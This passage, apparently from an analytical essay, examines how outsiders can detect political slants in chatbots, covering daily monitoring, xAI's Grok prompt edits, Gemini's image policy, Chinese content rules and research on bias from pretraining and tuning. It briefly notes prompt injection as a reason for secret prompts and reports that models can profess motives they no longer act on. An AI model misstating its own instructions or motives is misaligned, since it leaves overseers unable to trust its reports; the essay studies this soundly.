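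The test can also be too sensitive. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. A low p shows that the answers have changed, but not whether they have moved left or right, or whether the change has anything to do with politics. An auditor would then have to score the answers for political stance. Kröger and Barkett warn that existing methods for this seem too costly to run often and may miss small changes in emphasis.

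Frequent monitoring also raises the risk of false alarms. At a significance threshold of 0.05, an auditor who ran 30 independent daily tests would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm even if the developer changed nothing (1 − 0.95³⁰). Dividing the threshold by 30 keeps the monthly risk below 5% but makes small changes harder to detect. Testing this often is feasible. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) describes putting more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024.

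Even a correct alarm does not identify the cause. In the experiments only the prompt changed, but a commercial chatbot's weights, filters or search results may change on the same day. With web search on, a major news event alone could trigger the alarm. The method also compares averages, so it could miss an edit that made answers to liberals more liberal and answers to conservatives more conservative. Like a replay test, it cannot detect a policy that was in place throughout.

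A daily test of this kind would have had a fair chance of detecting the lines that xAI added to its system prompt on 6 July 2025, because they applied to ordinary questions and The New York Times found clear differences between answers under successive prompts. It would probably have missed the faulty code of 7 July, because general questions sent through the API don't include a hostile thread for the model to copy.

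Monitoring is most useful when combined with a public repository. If the chatbot's answers shift on the day of a commit, the auditor can ask the same questions under the old and new prompts to see whether the edit explains the shift. If the answers shift without a commit, either the developer has changed something it doesn't publish or outside events have affected the answers. The auditor can test the second possibility by asking other chatbots with web access the same questions, because a news event should affect several of them.

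### Reasons for secrecy and what users want

Neumann and colleagues list legitimate reasons for keeping a prompt confidential. Attackers who know the exact wording can write messages to override it (prompt injection), and users can look for gaps in the safety rules. Competitors could copy methods that took a developer months to refine. Secrecy may also help keep a chatbot's limits consistent, since fewer people will know how to get around them.

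These reasons are strong for some lines and weak for others. A rule against helping with weapons may work less well if everyone can study its wording. Publishing an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk of spreading misinformation seems unlikely to harm anything but the company's reputation. However, lines without political content can also create political risks. If trolls had read the instruction to match the tone of a post, they would have known how to make Grok offensive, but an outside reader might also have warned xAI about the problem.

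A developer could publish its instructions on political subjects and withhold those on security. Readers would then have to trust the developer to sort the instructions correctly. xAI's July account shows why sorting them is difficult, since only one of the three lines the company blamed mentioned politics.

Neumann and colleagues analysed official and leaked system prompts to establish what they usually cover, then surveyed 109 people for their views. The participants overwhelmingly said they wanted transparency about system prompts. They prioritised privacy and freedom from bias, and they also wanted some control over the instructions, though what counted as meaningful control depended on which part of the chatbot's behaviour was at issue.

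With 109 participants, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the survey can show a large majority but not small differences between groups. Participants can also easily tell a researcher that they favour transparency, but few users are likely to read a long prompt, and fewer still to compare versions. Publishing prompts can still help those who don't read them, because a few readers can alert everyone else, as happened with Grok's line about Musk and Trump.

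### Disclosure as a condition of federal contracts

Governments can require disclosure from companies that sell to them. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which, as quoted by Mediaite, requires chatbots to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order applies to language models that federal agencies buy, and developers can still sell other versions to the public. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

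Under the order, a vendor can show that it is open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications, its evaluations or other relevant documents. A vendor could therefore submit favourable test results and keep the prompt to itself. The order also directs the budget office to avoid, where practicable, requiring the disclosure of model weights. Vendors submit their documents to the agency, which has no general duty under the order to publish them. The agency may also receive a product with different instructions from the public app, so even full disclosure might not explain the answers that ordinary users get.

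The order allows developers to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output only if the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Read literally, it might have allowed xAI's July 2025 line about biased media in a government product, because xAI had published it. The February line about Musk and Trump would have been harder to defend, since users had to discover it themselves.

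## What a visible instruction can and cannot prove

After a case like xAI's February line about Musk and Trump, it is tempting to suspect a hidden instruction behind every slanted answer. Whether that suspicion is reasonable depends on how often the same slant appears without an instruction. In terms of odds,

odds(policy, given the slant) = odds(policy) × P(slant | policy) / P(slant | no policy).

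The visible cases show that a policy can produce a slant, so a slant may be likely when there is a policy. They don't show how likely a slant is without a policy, and the experiment with Llama 2 and Chinese state media showed that training text can produce one too. If a slant is equally likely with or without a policy, observing one is not evidence for or against a policy. An outsider therefore has to look for a more specific feature of the answers, one that is common under a policy and rare without one.

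### Marks of an explicit policy

An edit to a prompt or filter takes effect at once, so the chatbot's answers should change suddenly, and they should change back quickly if the developer reverses the edit. Many instructions name a subject, so the change should appear mostly in answers about that subject. The chatbot's app may also answer differently from its API, as in the election tests.

| Mark | Gemini's images, 2024 | Grok, 2025 | Chinese models |
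|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden onset | Unclear, because the fault appeared in a new feature | Yes, on 14 May and 8 July | Possible for filters, not for trained behaviour |
| Quick reversal | No, Google withdrew the feature for six months | Yes, within hours or days | No |
| Concentration on named topics | Only loosely, since it affected people in any setting | Yes in February and May, no in July | Yes for refusals, less so for official messaging |
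| Difference between app and API | Unknown | Yes, for the business version | In some tests of DeepSeek |

Grok comes closest to showing all four marks. Gemini would have lacked most of them, even though Google admitted its policy. The policy probably applied from the feature's first day, so there was no earlier behaviour to compare it with. Chinese content rules work partly through training, which is slow to change. The absence of these marks is therefore weak evidence against a policy.

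The signs of a political instruction can also appear when no such instruction is known. For example, a new model version can change many answers overnight. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites research by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. That looks like a filter for one subject in one language, but uneven safety training could also have caused it. According to the same article, outsiders usually can't tell which step produced a behaviour, because developers disclose only part of the process.

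How easily an instruction changes the answers also depends on the weights. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained versions of a small Llama model on Democratic or Republican survey answers and then tried to change the models' answers without retraining. One intervention flipped 58% of answers, on average, in versions that had been neutral after both of two training stages, but only 2% in versions that had leaned Republican after both. A small response to an edit, even a bold one, may therefore mean that training had fixed the stance firmly.

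### Left-leaning answers before and after tuning

The most discussed slant without a known instruction behind it is the left lean of many models, both American and other. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through role-played political dilemmas and had other models score them from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Seven averaged between about 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The judges scored a deliberately balanced answer at 15.5, so zero was not really the neutral point. Measured from 15.5, Claude was about 9 points to the left, Llama about 23 to the left and Grok about 23 to the right.

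This lean shows few signs of coming from a prompt edit. Studies have reported it since at least 2023, with no known starting date and no sudden reversal across the industry. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked models 46 questions from a large survey of American voters, and all 41 models in the comparison leaned Democratic overall. The lean was strongest on subjects such as healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. GPT-6.1 Sol still favoured Democrats through the API with web search off, which is further evidence against a prompt edit in that model's case.

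One company's prompt edit can't explain a political lean that many companies' models share. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) infers that the models draw on similar, politically tilted training data. That is plausible, but the similarity could also come from tuning, if developers hire similar raters, write similar guidelines or train on output from each other's models.

Comparing a base model, which has only been pretrained, with its tuned version can help separate these explanations. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier studies, mostly from 2023 and 2024, in which tuned models leaned further left than their base versions. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found that base models scored close to zero and shifted significantly to the left after instruction tuning, though even the most biased models were not extreme.

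Aldahoul and colleagues made the same comparison for three families of models. On their scale, the average strong Democrat scored −3.06 with the 2022 survey questions. Qwen 2.5 moved 3.4 points to the left after tuning, Falcon 3 moved 2.9 and Llama 3.1 moved 1.0. Llama moved least because its base version was already at −1.73. All three tuned versions ended near −2.75, and the 2024 questions gave similar results. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces the partisan lean or substantially amplifies it.

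A base model that answered at random would also score near the centre, so a central score does not necessarily mean moderate positions. The researchers checked for random answers by reversing the order of "support" and "oppose". The three base models' answers agreed more than 85% of the time across the two orders. A fourth, Mistral Nemo, always chose the first option and was excluded. The three models' answers were therefore stable, but they were a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative positions. Tuning made the mix more consistent and more liberal.

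Other evidence suggests that pretraining plays a larger role. In *PoliticsBench*, a base and a tuned version of Qwen scored almost the same, 25.7 and 26.1. Ceron and colleagues also found that political stances were already in place before tuning, although the tuning data for one of their models, OLMo 3, was more lopsided than the pretraining data. It had about 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in the first tuning stage and 4.5 in the second, compared with 1.7 to 2.6 in the pretraining collections.

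These results may conflict less than they seem to. Pretraining could give a model the associations behind a partisan outlook, and tuning could determine how much they affect its answers. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) found evidence for this inside Llama 3.1 8B. The base model had an internal direction that separated partisan positions, and alignment training left it in place but disconnected it from the output. Tam interprets this as a learned norm of neutrality. Aldahoul and colleagues, however, found a stronger lean in a larger, tuned Llama. The type of question may explain the difference, since a survey that accepts only "support" or "oppose" doesn't allow a neutral answer.

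If Tam is right, a chatbot that gives neutral answers can still contain a partisan structure, which a small change might reconnect to its answers. A sudden slant after a prompt edit could then have two causes, the new instruction and a lean already in the weights.

Tuning sometimes reverses what a model learned in pretraining instead of amplifying it. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* found such reversals, and the one on state security was still strong in the largest Llama model.

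### How tuning can create a lean without a decision

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through tuning to see when their stances changed. Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers, and often very early in that stage. How the stances changed depended on the examples. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first 9% of the training steps. With another dataset, Alpaca, the neutral share hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points.

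Preference tuning then changed the stances much less, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually expressed similar positions. Bhatia and colleagues show that a developer can change a model's political stance by choosing a general-purpose dataset for reasons unrelated to politics. They did not examine pretraining, so their result doesn't show that tuning matters more.

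The researchers suspect that WildChat made models more neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which often refused to take sides. One company's policy on political answers could therefore affect another company's model. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in distillation, where the student model acquired its teacher's value preferences even when the training text contained no explicit opinion questions.

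They also measured what happens to an imbalance in the tuning data. For the political comparison, they used 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and mixed the two parties' answers in proportions from 0 to 100%. They scored the resulting model by

agreement = D / (D + R),

where D and R are the numbers of its answers that match the Democratic and the Republican majority. On questions that the training had covered in other words, models that answered directly amplified the imbalance. Training data with 60% Democratic answers would therefore tend to produce an agreement score above 0.6. When the models reasoned before answering, the score stayed closer to the proportion in the data.

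The lean also spread, though less strongly, to questions the training had not covered. A moderate imbalance in the examples can therefore produce a broader lean that no one chose. Removing it may take deliberate work. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data brought every version back to about equal agreement, but a common form of preference tuning left strongly partisan versions close to where they started.

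### Written guidelines that end up in the weights

A political slant that appears gradually and across many subjects is better explained by training than by a prompt edit, but developers can train models to follow written guidelines. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a public document on the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, "directly shapes Claude's behavior", according to its preface. OpenAI uses its Model Spec in a similar way, and usually writes it to describe behaviour it hopes to achieve within about three months. A policy trained into a model this way would take effect with a new model rather than overnight, could affect many subjects at once, and would be present in both the app and the API. From outside, its effects would look much like those of training data.

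Experiments on open models show how a document can change political answers indirectly. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on documents about a different specification. One specification explained a preference for certain cheeses by their affordability, the other by their association with America. Both copies then received the same fine-tuning on examples about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone who examined only these examples would have found no politics in them. Yet the second copy endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions, while the first preferred affordable items in unrelated areas such as art and transport.

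This effect may not survive the rest of commercial training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that a model trained on a written charter followed it 90% of the time when the later examples were ambiguous, as the cheese examples were. Small amounts of conflicting data made the effect unreliable, so examples that contradict a guideline can override its influence on a model's politics.

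Even if developers follow a document closely, its text doesn't determine the political result. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Claude's constitution into 329 separate items that another model could score, and used 89 of them to calculate a reward for each answer:

reward = Σ wᵢ scoreᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of item i. They then raised the weight for conservative argumentation, lowered the weight for liberal argumentation by the same amount, and trained three open models on the answers with the highest rewards. All three moved to the right, including on political topics that the researchers had left out of training. The range of possible leans was comparable to the range among existing models.

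Gaebler and colleagues built their own training process rather than reproducing Anthropic's, but their result means two developers could adopt the same constitution word for word and end up with politically different models. Publishing the constitution would not reveal the weight given to each principle, whether the developer set those weights explicitly or they emerged from raters' judgements.

The guidelines could also produce an unintended political lean. A consistent lean in OpenAI's models would go against its stated default of objectivity, but a rule on another subject might still cause one. Anthropic believes that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. It gives the example of a rule always to recommend professional help, which might teach Claude to protect itself at the user's expense. A rule about avoiding offence or harm might similarly make a model more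 receptive to one side's arguments on welfare or discrimination, though no developer has published a test of this.

The title of *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes a much stronger claim. But Gaebler and colleagues moved models towards conservative positions with little effect on how harmful the answers were. Their experiment suggests that a left lean is not inevitable, though it may be a common result of current guidelines.

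Sergey Brin admitted that Google didn't fully understand why Gemini leaned left. This is more consistent with an unintended effect of training than with a secret instruction, although he had an interest in describing it that way. As with the Chinese rules, only a comparison of models tuned with and without the suspected guideline could settle the question.

### Why known edits are not typical

Even where policy is the cause, the known cases are a poor guide to what developers usually do, because some edits are easier to notice than others. In an invented example, developers make 100 political edits to their system prompts. Ten are crude, such as an instruction to raise one subject in every conversation, and 90 are mild changes of emphasis.

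| Invented edits | Number | Chance of discovery | Become known | Stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| Mild | 90 | 5% | 4.5 | 85.5 |
| Total | 100 | – | 12.5 | 87.5 |

Crude edits make up only 10% of the total, but on average 12.5 edits become known, and 64% of those are crude. Nearly all the hidden edits are mild, so someone who studied only the known cases would wrongly conclude that developers usually intervene clumsily.

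The known cases would also exaggerate the typical effect. Suppose each of the 10 crude edits shifts the answers by 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1, and each of the 90 mild edits shifts them by 0.05. The average shift is then 0.21 for the known edits but only 0.075 for all 100. The mild edits still have more influence in total (90 × 0.05 = 4.5, against 10 × 0.30 = 3).

Nobody knows the discovery rates, so we can't estimate the number of hidden edits from the number of known ones. If outsiders discovered only 1% of mild edits, the same 4.5 known ones would imply about 450 in total. If there were very few mild edits, the known cases would include nearly all edits.

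Real cases are more likely to become public when the fault is obvious, as with Gemini's wartime soldiers or Grok's remarks on South Africa. Users found the less obvious February line because Grok showed its reasoning. Users are also more likely to complain about answers they dislike, so a slant that most of them share may get little attention.

xAI's lines of 6 July 2025 are an exception, because the company published them before anyone had complained about their effects. They may therefore be a better guide to ordinary edits, and the replay test found that the updates of that period moved answers in both directions. But they come from one company, whose owner had publicly demanded a change. The Chinese rules are also public whatever their effect.

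### From instruction to motive

An authentic instruction is good evidence of what a developer wanted the model to do, but it may not show why. OpenAI promises never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to "intentionally compromise objectivity". A replay test could show that a message had made ChatGPT less objective, but not that OpenAI intended this. A developer can also have several motives for one rule. Anthropic acknowledges that it may consider commercial viability, legal constraints and its reputation when writing its more specific guidelines for Claude.

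Asking the chatbot doesn't help much either, because a model can invent instructions or state motives that don't guide its behaviour. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, models kept professing the motivations they had learned from the charter even when they no longer acted on them.

Google said that Gemini's diversity policy was meant to serve users around the world, and OpenAI's early trial of DALL·E 3 shows that image generators had a bias to correct. Commercial caution would have led to the same policy, since pictures of only white doctors could also have caused a scandal. Critics saw an ideological preference for diversity over accuracy, and Gemini's refusals to draw white couples are the best evidence for that view. An error would explain why the policy extended to pictures of German soldiers in 1943.

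These explanations are compatible, because Google could have chosen the aim deliberately and applied it carelessly. Correction and ideology are also hard to separate in principle, because a developer that wants to correct pictures of doctors has to decide whether they should match the medical profession, the general population or some other standard. Google's internal target would show what it was trying to correct. Its test results from before the launch would be even more useful. Carelessness would be a good explanation if nobody had tested historical requests, but a poor one if testers had reported the historical errors and managers had kept the policy anyway.

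The motives behind Grok's edits may differ. The February line protected Musk and Trump from criticism, which fits an owner's wishes. But xAI said that Musk was not involved, and an employee may have guessed what would please him or acted out of personal loyalty. System logs could confirm who made the change, and earlier messages might show whether anyone had asked for it. The same records would help explain the 14 May edit, since xAI has never named the person responsible. Error is the most likely explanation for the faulty code of 7 July, though xAI had written the old instructions deliberately.

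The evidence for Musk's influence is stronger for the lines of 6 July, because he had publicly complained about Grok's answers and promised a new version. He may have wanted Grok to share his politics, or he may have believed he was correcting bias in the media and the training data. A chatbot that differs from its competitors could also be good for business. We can't tell his motive from the text of the prompts. According to Khetan and Khetan, a later Grok prompt told the model to "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when a user tried to force a partisan answer. Someone who wanted neutrality or someone who considered their own views neutral could have written that instruction.

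It would be more informative to know what xAI did when a correction produced answers that Musk disliked. A company trying to remove bias should accept well-supported answers that contradict its owner, while one trying to please him would edit the prompt again. The known evidence is mixed. After Musk objected to Grok's answer on the greatest threat to Western civilization, the answer changed to one of his concerns, but in the prompt of 15 July xAI told Grok not to rely on his stated beliefs. xAI's internal tests and its reasons for rejecting particular answers would show which motive usually prevailed.

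In China, the legal duty is documented, but the state's reasons for imposing it may differ from developers' reasons for complying. Officials may want to protect the Communist Party's rule, prevent disorder or keep false information from spreading. The Interim Measures' ban on harming the nation's image has no exception for accurate statements, so accuracy can't be its only purpose.

A developer may censor because it has to, because it fears an inspection and goes further than it needs to, or because its managers agree with the policy. Some refusals may be filter errors. The legal duty alone can't explain why Chinese models differ so much, including in the refusal rates that Pan and Xu measured. A regulator's written comments on a filing would show which answers the developer had to change and which it chose to change.

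A version for users abroad would provide another test. If a developer removed the official stance from it, legal duty would be the likely reason for keeping the stance at home. If the stance remained, the developer might agree with it, fear criticism at home or want to avoid the cost of training a second model. Internal cost estimates could help distinguish these reasons, as could evidence that the developer had kept the stance even where removing it was cheap.
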